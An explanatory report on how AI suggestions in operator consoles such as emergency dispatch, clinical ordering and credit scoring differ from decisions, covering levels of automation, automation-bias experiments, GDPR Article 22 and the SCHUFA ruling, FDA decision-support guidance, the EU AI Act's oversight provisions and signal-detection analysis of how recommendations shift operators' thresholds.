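# AI suggestions in operator consoles: dismissal, timeouts and the line between advice and decision

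## What advisory mode is and how a suggestion reaches an operator

A console is one or more screens through which one person, the operator, follows a stream of cases and acts on them. The operator is responsible for each choice. Operators include emergency dispatchers, air traffic controllers, clinicians entering prescriptions, customer-support agents and engineers who direct coding agents (AI systems that write and change software). Many consoles now also display an AI model's output next to the case.

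In advisory mode, the console shows the operator the AI's output as a suggestion, which the operator can use or ignore. Nothing happens unless the operator acts. A common argument for such systems is that they save operators time. Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, noted that plant operators cannot always diagnose and respond to a fault in the time available. It described a support system that would quickly give them assessments and recommendations without taking over their role.

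The running example is an invented emergency-dispatch console. A caller reports a man at a bus stop who is shouting and has fallen twice. Software transcribes the call and sends the text to a model, and a few seconds later a panel beside the dispatcher's notes shows "Send police". The dispatcher has three buttons below the panel, for police, ambulance and fire, and no vehicle leaves until the dispatcher presses one. "Send police" is a recommendation, meaning a suggestion that names an action. If the panel had shown "risk of violence", that would have been a descriptive flag, which describes a feature of the case without suggesting an action. The dispatcher knows that low blood sugar can look like drunkenness, and may well send an ambulance.

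Real consoles have similar parts. In customer support, Webex's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions* describes an assistant that fills in a new case form from the conversation for the agent to check and approve. In clinical ordering, HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard for health software, sets out how a hospital's record system requests advice while a clinician works and displays it on "cards". In software projects, GitHub's *Safe Rollout* describes a "staged" setting in which maintainers preview an automated workflow's proposed changes before the workflow may write anything.

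### From shadow mode to autonomous action

Before a dispatch centre shows anyone the panel, it can run the model in shadow mode, in which the AI works on live cases but the operator does not see its output. This practice is most developed in medicine. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. One hospital evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, kept the AI's findings from radiologists and other clinicians throughout, and the evaluators reviewed those findings afterwards.

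A silent period can reveal problems in a model that performed well on old data. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live cases, which is no better than chance. The developers found that the live patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets. No clinician had acted on the bad predictions. Even so, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such evaluations. An international project is now trying to fill that gap, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines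 for safer AI use in medicine*.

Shadow mode can measure how often the model is right, but not how operators respond to its output, because they never see it. GitHub uses the term "shadow evaluation" for a different kind of test, in which a workflow makes real changes to a disposable copy of a project to check that it can make them successfully. Maintainers can inspect the results.

Arrangements beyond shadow mode are usually classified with a scale from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, including partly autonomous ones that a person supervises. Its ten levels of automation run from a computer that offers no assistance (level 1) to one that decides everything and ignores the human (level 10). At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options,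 at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up it acts on its own, and the levels differ in what it tells the human. The scale gives the following arrangements for the dispatch console.

| Arrangement | What the dispatcher sees | If the dispatcher does nothing | Level |
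|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | No AI output | No car leaves | 1, from the dispatcher's side |
| Advisory mode | "Send police", beside the ordinary buttons | No car leaves | 2 to 4 |
| Approval of each action | "Police car ready. Approve?" | The car waits | 5 |
| Action unless vetoed | "Sending police in 15 seconds. Cancel?" | The car leaves | 6 |
| Autonomous action | A notice that the car has left, or nothing | The car has already left | 7 to 10 |

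The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one for an operator. Up to level 5, the case stays as it was if the operator is busy, undecided or out of the room, but at level 6 the machine goes ahead if the operator doesn't respond. The 15-second countdown is an answer timer, which limits how long the system waits for the operator before acting by itself. Some coding agents also have answer timers.

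Advisory mode is similar to approval of each action, since in both nothing happens without the operator. They differ in who is doing the job. An operator in advisory mode is already doing it and could finish with the panel switched off. When a system asks for approval, it has taken on the job itself, and work stops until someone answers. Products can combine features of both. A clinician who presses the button on one of HL7's cards can create, change or delete an order in one step, which works like level 5, but the clinician can also ignore the card and write the order by hand.

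One console can also span several levels at once. Webex lets administrators set the assistant's actions as "moderated", which need the agent's approval, or "unmoderated", which run first and notify the agent afterwards. Both kinds appear in the same assistant panel. The HL7 standard likewise has "system actions", which are sent with the cards and may be applied by the hospital's software without being shown to the user. The label "advisory" therefore has to be checked for each action rather than applied to a whole product.

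Newer scales for AI agents assume a machine that does the work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It uses "operator" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a user who directs everything the agent does. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. Keeping users from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals is listed as an open design problem. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five roles to grade the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, with stricter governance at the higher levels. Advisory mode doesn't fit neatly into any of the five roles, because in all of them the agent carries out at least part of the task.

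Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that placing levels of automation on a single line from human control to computer control makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control, when a well-designed machine such as a surgical robot can give its user finer control than bare hands. He also recalls that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by splitting automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These stages help describe the dispatch console, which transcribes calls with no human involvement but only advises on the choice of service. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected. The scale is still a good way to state what happens when the operator does nothing, but it measures the operator's freedom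 poorly, since two consoles at level 4 can differ greatly in how hard they make it to disagree.

### The life of one suggestion

A suggestion starts at a point in the work where someone has decided that advice would help. In the HL7 standard these points are called "hooks", and examples include opening a patient's chart and signing an order. At a hook, the record system calls the advice service and sends it the identities of the user and the patient. It can also send relevant records, which saves the service the time of fetching them. Records can become outdated, however, and the standard lists advice based on outdated patient data as a safety risk. The dispatcher has the same problem when the caller mentions the man's medical bracelet ten seconds after the model has received the transcript.

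The output then has to arrive in time. HL7 asks services to respond within about 500 milliseconds. Where an insurer's system supplies the cards, a rule quoted in HL7's issue tracker allows five seconds, to be met 95% of the time. Both limits keep the clinician from waiting at a stalled screen. The response deadline is a separate limit, the latest moment at which a suggestion can arrive and still leave the operator time to weigh it before acting. A suggestion to "Send police" that arrives at second thirty-nine is no use to a dispatcher who has to choose within forty seconds, even if the software responded promptly once called. A model timeout occurs when the model misses the response deadline.

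Arrival does not guarantee display, either. Under the HL7 standard the hospital's software may show a card but has no duty to.

Once the suggestion is on the screen, the operator can do several things with it:

- **Accept it.** The dispatcher presses the police button, or a clinician clicks the suggested order.
- **Edit it.** Webex's agents can change the prefilled details before approving, and the system keeps a trail of the original and the changes.
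- **Dismiss it.** Dismissal means removing or passing over a suggestion without acting on it. If the operator chooses against it on the record, say by sending an ambulance while the log shows "Send police", that is an override.
- **Ignore it.** The dispatcher carries on with the call and never touches the panel.
- **Give no answer.** The console is waiting for a response, and none comes.

Records of these responses are incomplete. Under the HL7 standard, the feedback a hospital sends has two possible outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden", and a card that a clinician closes without comment counts as overridden. The service receives no feedback on a card that the clinician ignores, in part because the clinician might still act on it later. A developer who counts only the feedback will therefore miss clinicians who saw the card and ignored it, as well as those who never noticed it.

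### Where advice can fail

Advice can go wrong at three points in this process: the operator may mistake it for a decision, ignoring it may burden the operator, or it may arrive late or not at all.

An operator who mistakes a suggestion for a decision stops checking it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to do nothing because there is none, despite other available evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka separates two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated directive without verifying it, or despite contrary signs. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In her first experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flight task with 100 events to respond to. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Six of the aid's directives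 were wrong, and the gauges and map on the same screen showed this. Those with the aid followed 3.92 of the six on average, and 23% followed all six.

They knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, and they put the aid's accuracy at about 82% when it was really 94%. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance, meaning accepting wrong outputs or delegating when one should not, as a behaviour separate from the feeling of trust. That distinction fits this result, since a person can doubt a system and still follow it to save time or effort. The law has its own tests for when a nominal suggestion counts as a decision, but this behaviour makes the question matter in practice.

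Ignoring a suggestion always takes some effort, even if only a glance to read it. It takes more when the panel covers the call notes or requires a typed reason before it will close, and at some point agreeing becomes easier. A high volume of suggestions adds another problem, alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after seeing many of them, especially unhelpful ones. Taction Software's *Healthcare IT Glossary*, a vendor's guide, warns that clinicians who receive too many cards will dismiss all of them, including the critical ones. High override rates may be a symptom of alert fatigue, but they can also mean that the advice was bad and the clinicians were right to reject it.

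Skitka's experiment suggests that late or missing advice can do harm, because operators with an aid do not work as they would without one. The aid gave no prompt on six events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 among students who had worked without it. The aid helped enough on other events that students who had it still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* also found both benefit and harm in a clinical task. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no decision support.

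Divided attention is part of the explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete for their attention, that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A dispatcher who is talking to a caller while watching a panel works under those conditions. An empty panel may mean that the model found nothing worth suggesting or that it timed out, and the dispatcher can't tell which unless the console shows it.

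## The difference between a suggestion and a decision

On a console, a decision is the step that settles what happens to the case. Before that step, the software can steer the operator towards an outcome, weakly or strongly. The table shows the range from plain information to a decision, as it might appear on the dispatch console.

| Term | Meaning | On the dispatch console |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A fact about the case, without any assessment | "Caller is at the Mill Road bus stop" |
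| Descriptive flag | The model's assessment of a feature of the case, without an action | "Risk of violence" |
| Recommendation | An action for the operator to consider | "Send police" |
| Directive | An action that the organisation expects the operator to carry out | "Send police", in a centre whose rules tell dispatchers to follow the panel |
| Default | An outcome that stands unless the operator changes it | The form opens with a tick beside "Police", and pressing "Send" sends a police car |
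| Decision | The step that settles the outcome | The dispatcher presses "Send" and the car leaves |

"Send police" appears twice in the table because the same words can be a recommendation, if the dispatcher may freely ignore them, or a directive, if a supervisor reprimands dispatchers who do. Researchers have experimented with phrasing, but an instruction that a supervisor enforces remains a directive however it is worded.

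A flag that only describes a call can also determine the response. Suppose the centre has a standing rule that police go to every call with a "risk of violence" flag. The panel names no action, but once the flag appears, the dispatcher has to send police.

### The argument from the last word

People who describe a system as advisory often rely on a short argument:

1. A person has the last word on each case.
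2. Whoever has the last word makes the decision.
3. So the system's output is only advice.

When a consumer asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated her credit score, it replied that it only sent information to its business partners and that they made the actual decisions about contracts.

Whether a person makes the final decision is a question of fact, and sometimes nobody does. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, describes an Austrian consumer who applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process and found that a score from the credit agency KSV1870 had determined the outcome and that no person had taken part in the rejection.

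In other cases a person makes the final decision in name only. A dispatcher who has five seconds left and has read only the panel can still press the ambulance button, but has no grounds for doing so.

A person can have the last word without making the decision. A clerk who stamps every form that a manager has initialled has the last word on each form, but the manager decides. The clerk would be deciding only if the clerk's own assessment could change the result. Having the last word still matters, because the person who acts last can usually stop a mistake and will often have to answer for it. But people can have to answer for an outcome they had little part in choosing.

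The argument also assumes that each case contains only one decision. The Austrian authority found that KSV1870 made one automated decision when it produced and sent the score, and that the supplier made another when its software rejected the customer. So an output may itself be a decision, even when a bank or a dispatcher makes one too.

### Four practical tests

An organisation can examine its own console with four questions, none of which is enough alone.

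Asking what happens if the operator does nothing separates advisory mode, where the system takes no action, from action unless vetoed, where it goes ahead. This is the easiest question to answer, because a tester can leave the console alone and watch. But it misses cases such as a lender whose staff must click "Refuse" on every low score. Nothing happens there without a click, so the system looks advisory even though the staff have no choice.

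One test is whether the operator could have reached the choice without the output, which requires evidence, skill and time. The dispatcher hears the caller directly and could choose a service with the panel switched off. A loan officer who sees only a score could not decide without it. Managers can check this by asking operators to record their choice on some cases before the output appears. Occasional checks may understate the output's influence, because a recommendation can change how an operator reads the evidence.

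Departing from the output can mean extra clicks, a typed reason or a call to a supervisor, and it also exposes the operator to blame. A dispatcher who wrongly follows "Send police" can point to the panel, but one who wrongly sends an ambulance against the panel's advice has to defend that choice alone. The useful measure is how much more effort and blame operators face for departing than for agreeing. If both take one click but only departures go to a manager for review, the console is pushing operators towards agreement.

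Most organisations could work out from their logs how often operators depart from the model's suggestions, but the answer is the hardest of the four to interpret. Agreement in 99% of cases may mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it, while agreement in 50% may mean that operators think independently or that the model is poor. The rate becomes informative once the organisation also knows how often the model was wrong and whether operators departed from its suggestions in those cases.

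### When a credit score is a decision

European data protection law has had to distinguish suggestions from decisions because one of its rules applies only to decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. At first sight, a score that a bank's staff consider before making their own decision falls outside the rule.

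The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different view in SCHUFA, *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

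The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. The Court located the decision at SCHUFA rather than at the bank, which made the automation condition easy to meet, because SCHUFA calculated scores by machine and anything the bank's staff did came afterwards. To establish the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that producing a score is a decision where the score "plays a determining role" in granting credit.

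The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank's action counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give the applicant that information, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. This gap arises in an arrangement with three parties, not when a dispatch centre or bank runs its own model, so it's less clear how far the judgment applies to advice that an organisation produces for its own staff.

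Nathan Genicot, writing in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion and evidence when another weighs it among other factors. This is awkward because the credit agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how a future customer will use the score. One solution he considers is to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. That would make the duty easy to apply, but it would also cover scores that lenders treat as advice.

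Regulators applied the judgment in 2025. In the energy case, the Austrian authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting the complainant's scores for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents. The authority accepted that the supplier's own automated screening was necessary for a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for not explaining it. On 30 September 2025, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not giving customers meaningful information about automated rejections of their credit card applications. According to datenschutz notizen, both cases involved rejections without any human intervention, so they don't settle how much review by a loan officer would take a score outside Article 22.

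Article 22 may soon change. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed a compromise in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It would keep the prohibition with limited exceptions, but would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the following day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

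### Options, directives and time in US medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to separate advice from other outputs to decide which software it regulates as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a device if it meets four criteria. The first two concern the data it handles and exclude, for example, software that analyses medical images. Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Criterion 4 requires it to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them.

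The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and reissued with a correction on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. A list of treatment options meets Criterion 3, whether or not the software ranks them, but a specific diagnostic or treatment "output or directive" does not. This definition of a directive is broader than the one in the table above, because a single specific answer can fail even if the clinician doesn't have to follow it. If the same test were applied to a dispatch console, "Ambulance, police" would count as options, but "Send police" alone probably would not.

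The FDA now softens this rule. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a specific approved antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Hiding reasonable alternatives would not qualify software for this policy. The policy also affects only enforcement, and the FDA still interprets a single specific output as failing Criterion 3.

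The agency is stricter about software for critical, time-sensitive tasks. It does not consider such software to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent. For instance, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can benefit from the leniency towards single outputs, but the same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. An alarm that detects possible sepsis from patient records is also a device.

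The 24-hour prediction and the sepsis alarm can both be purely descriptive, without naming a treatment, yet the clinician has little time to question them. A dispatcher who sees "Risk of violence" and has forty seconds to choose is in much the same position. Replacing "Send police" with that flag would not give the dispatcher more time to check it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the guidance changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds helpful clarifications but no fundamental deregulatory shift. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) say the changes to policy or legal interpretation are more than minor, and find it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The FDA's text partly supports both views. The four criteria come from the statute and remain in place,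 but the leniency towards single recommendations matters a great deal to developers whose products make them. The correction of 29 January deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making on two pages, but the reissued text still treats urgency as an obstacle under Criterion 4.

When the FDA regulates software as a device, it won't take the clinician's review for granted and wants oversight of the software itself, but the clinician may still be the one making the decision.

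### The power to disregard an output

The EU's AI Act places duties on those who build and use high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess credit, classify emergency calls or dispatch emergency services (Annex III). Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (Article 14(4)(b)). They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output (Article 14(4)(d)).

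Both provisions are needed, because a button for overriding the panel gives little protection if dispatchers never consider pressing it, and dispatchers who know about automation bias still need the button.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act places the duty of awareness awkwardly. The duty falls expressly on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls much of what causes automation bias, such as workload and training. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and they think this can plausibly be read to include a duty to address automation bias. They also reject the view that a warning notice would be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

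Proving a breach would be difficult. One wrong approval rarely shows automation bias, since a careful person can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of oversight, including time stamps that might show inattention. But the experts would also need to know the right answer. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research, the provider of a hiring system treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. An employer might still judge the selection fair, and discrimination law doesn't bind the employer to the provider's threshold. If the overseer lets the result stand, it's hard to tell whether they relied too much on the system or disagreed with its designers about fairness.

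Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI inside products such as medical devices.

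### Whose choice it is

Philosophers ask whether a choice is still the operator's own when the operator follows a recommendation, a question these laws mostly leave aside. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. Accountability is about who deserves blame or praise, answerability is about who can explain and justify the choice, and attributability is about whose values the choice expresses. These can fall to different people, as when a manager takes the blame for a decision that an employee made.

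Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter with many applicants and one job. If she reads the applications herself, her choice reflects how she weighs team spirit, specialist skills and diversity. If she follows a ranking tool without knowing how it weighs work experience against education, her choice reflects values she never endorsed, although she still makes the offer and her employer can still hold her accountable. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. It can occur even when the tool describes every candidate correctly, because the tool may still rank them by priorities Susan would reject. The gap remains even if her priorities happen to match the tool's, because she has to know what the tool favours before its ranking can express her judgement.

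One remedy is to show operators which values are built into the tool, so they can endorse or reject them. Zeiser doubts that current explanation methods are enough. A heat map can show which part of an image a model relied on, but the user still has to work out whether that was a good reason for the output. Another remedy is to let users set the priorities themselves.

A third option is to restrict the tool to description. A system that labels a mole "potentially cancerous" leaves the doctor and patient to choose between removing it, watching it and doing nothing. The dispatch centre could likewise show "Risk of violence" and drop "Send police". Zeiser accepts that this removes the most obvious problems, but argues that descriptions also depend on value judgements. Someone had to define violence, choose the calls the model learned from, and decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer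 violent callers. A cautious dispatcher and a bold one would accept different numbers of false alarms, but both see the same flag.

One objection is that people borrow judgements all the time. Doctors rely on studies they haven't checked, and dispatchers follow printed protocols that someone else wrote. If each borrowed judgement made a choice less their own, professionals could call hardly any of their choices their own. Zeiser grants that some borrowing is unavoidable, but replies that the value judgements in machine learning are harder to find because developers often make them by intuition and don't write them down. This is a good reason to document a model's development, but a weaker reason to treat AI as a special case, since an old protocol can be just as obscure to the dispatcher who follows it.

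The more persuasive part of the account is that a decision can be more or less attributable to the operator. A dispatcher who knows that the model flags shouting as violence, and has heard this caller slur his words, can use the flag and still make her own choice. The choice is less attributable to a new colleague who sees only a red label. Descriptive support usually leaves more of the decision to the operator than a recommendation does, though a standing rule or a short deadline can remove that advantage.

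In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a paper mainly about life choices such as careers, Ji (2026) objects that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system. Ji asks whether the person being judged can still understand and question the judgement. This helps explain why the law and the philosophy can give different answers about the same case. Article 22 protects the loan applicant, who needs an explanation whether or not the loan officer feels the choice was his own.

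### A lender who follows a good score

A lender might object that its officers almost always follow the score because the score is good. On this view, a high rate of agreement shows competence, and it would be perverse to treat the score as a decision just because the officers sensibly trust it.

Agreement alone proves little. Suppose a score gives the wrong answer in 20 of every 1,000 applications. At one bank, officers read each file and depart from the score in exactly those 20 cases. At another, they depart from it in 20 cases picked at random. Both banks log 98% agreement. The first makes no errors. The second can expect to correct fewer than one of the score's mistakes and spoil about 20 good answers, which leaves about 39 errors, compared with 20 if it had followed the score every time. Giving a person the last word can therefore make decisions worse, so an organisation that wants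 a human check has to find out whether the check works.

Lenders also often lack the evidence to show that the score is good. They learn whether approved borrowers repay, but never whether the people they refused would have repaid. If officers refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the bank learns almost nothing about that score's mistakes. It could learn more by approving a small random sample of low-scoring applicants, or by giving officers test files with deliberate errors in the score.

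The reasoning in SCHUFA would apply to the lender even if its score were highly accurate, because the CJEU's test considered the score's role in the outcome and not its accuracy. This seems right, because an applicant whom a generally accurate score gets wrong needs an explanation as much as anyone else. The lender's better defence is that its officers assess the file independently and would have refused the same people without the score, so they agree with the score without drawing strongly on it. To show this, the lender would need records of what officers concluded before they saw the score.

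Without such records, the lender most plausibly made its real decision earlier, when it adopted the score. If a credit committee examined what the score rewards, tested its errors and chose the threshold, the committee is responsible for the policy and can defend it. The loan officer who clicks "Refuse" is carrying out that policy. This can be a reasonable way to lend, and it may treat applicants more consistently than officers would. But the score determines the outcome in each case, so the lender shouldn't tell the applicant that it was only advice.

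## How a recommendation changes the operator's own judgement

A recommendation can change what an operator chooses even when she has the time, evidence and freedom to reject it. Some of this influence is intended. If the panel is usually right, "Send police" is evidence that a call needs police, and a dispatcher who gave it no weight would be ignoring useful information. But a recommendation can also reduce the amount of evidence she wants before she sends police, and it can make the consequences worse for her if she rejects it and is wrong. Either effect can determine her decision, even without a rule or countdown.

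### The threshold for saying yes

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily that person says yes. Suppose a dispatcher must answer the question "Does this call need police?" and sends them if her answer is yes. Her hit rate, H, is the share of calls needing police to which she sends them, and the rest of those calls are misses. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of calls not needing police to which she sends them.

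The theory assumes that each call gives her some amount of evidence, that calls needing police give more on average, and that the evidence from both kinds of call follows bell curves of equal width. She says yes when the evidence passes a certain point, her decision criterion. Two formulas work back from her rates to her sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), and her criterion, c:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

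Z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.80) is about 0.84 and Z(0.20) is about −0.84. A higher d′ means she tells the calls apart better. A c of zero means she favours neither yes nor no, a positive c means she needs stronger evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means she says yes on weaker evidence.

Suppose the centre switches the panel off for a month and then on again, and counts the operator's results on 100 calls that needed police and 100 that did not.

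| | Panel off | Panel on |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| c | 0 | −0.43 |
| Correct choices out of 200 | 160 | 156 |

She is no better or worse at telling calls that need police from calls that don't, and her accuracy has hardly changed, but she now has half as many misses and 14 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how common each kind of call is. On these 200 calls, it is an improvement if a miss does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only one call in ten needed police, every ten misses avoided would bring 126 extra false alarms, and a miss would have to do more than 12.6 times as much harm.

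### An experiment with word puzzles

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether recommendations move the criterion in this way. They recruited 320 people in the UK through an online platform and analysed the results of 290. Each participant saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present in each set. The sets included misleading words that made false themes look plausible. Accepting a false theme counted as a false alarm, and rejecting a true one counted as a miss. Participants did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it.

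The simulated advice was a set of stored GPT-4 outputs, calibrated to be right 70% of the time. Each participant worked under one of five designs.

| Design | What participants received | Shift in c from the unaided group |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | No AI | |
| Recommendation | A yes-or-no answer | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | The answer, reasons and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | The answer and a tool for examining other readings | −0.21 |
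| Exploration alone | Evidence and uncertainty to examine, but no answer | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold significantly. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. Participants with a plain recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. In the plain and explained designs, the threshold fell further between training and test, so practice did not bring people back to their own threshold. The threshold shifted the most in the group that was also given reasons and signs of uncertainty.

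Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". It was hidden, because anyone who tracked only accuracy would have missed it. "Bias" is harder to justify, because it suggests that the unaided threshold was the right one. The baseline criterion c in their statistical model was 1.16, which is very conservative. At that criterion, a person with a d′ of 1 would find about 25% of the true themes and accept about 5% of the false ones. The largest shift in the experiment would lower the criterion to 0.82 and raise those rates to about 37% and 9%. If half the themes were true, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%.

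The lower threshold would therefore be an improvement for someone to whom a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, and a greater one where misses do more harm, as they may in an emergency centre. In the paper's opening example, two forensic analysts are trying to identify a suspect. A false alarm there means accusing an innocent person, so the caution may be worth keeping.

The sensitivity result is more troubling. Advice that is right 70% of the time contains information, so people who combine it well with their own reading should usually tell true themes from false ones better than people without it. Participants with recommendations said yes more readily, but they were not measurably better at telling the two apart. A single figure for c averages over all the puzzles, so it can't show whether people lowered their threshold only after the AI said yes, which would be reasonable, or after any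 advice at all.

The difference between recommending and exploring is less certain than the significance tests suggest. The estimates for a plain recommendation and for exploration alone differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. The experiment provides good evidence that recommendations lower the threshold on this task, but weaker evidence that exploration alone does not.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, on the grounds that knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. However, all the participants were lay people, and skill at word puzzles is quite different from a dispatcher's training. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less prone to automation bias. It concludes that training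 in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the risk. Both findings may be true, since a person can get better at catching wrong advice while still needing less evidence to say yes.

### The price of departing from advice

A recommendation can also change what happens to the operator after a mistake. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this mathematically for a person choosing between a safe and a risky option, such as a judge who can jail a defendant or release him. For the dispatcher, sending police is the safe option and sending an ambulance alone is the risky one.

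Let *a* be the loss from sending police to a call that doesn't need them, and *b* the loss from sending only an ambulance to a man who turns violent. If the probability of violence is *p*, sending police has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*a* and sending only an ambulance has an expected loss of *pb*. The two are equal when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), and above that point the operator should send police. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the threshold is 20%.

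Suppose the panel shows "Send police", but she sends the ambulance alone and the man attacks the crew. On top of the harm itself, she faces an inquiry into why she ignored the panel. McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal cost, Δ, which the person incurs only after departing from the recommendation and turning out to be wrong. The threshold then becomes *a*/(*a* + *b* + Δ). If Δ is 5, it falls from 20% to 10%. A dispatcher who puts the risk at 15%, having considered everything including the panel's advice, will now send police, although she shouldn't according to the centre's own costs.

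The recommendation can therefore give the operator information that changes *p*, which generally improves her choice. But the same recommendation can also make her fear blame, which changes the threshold and leads her to set aside things that only she knows, such as how the man sounds on the line.

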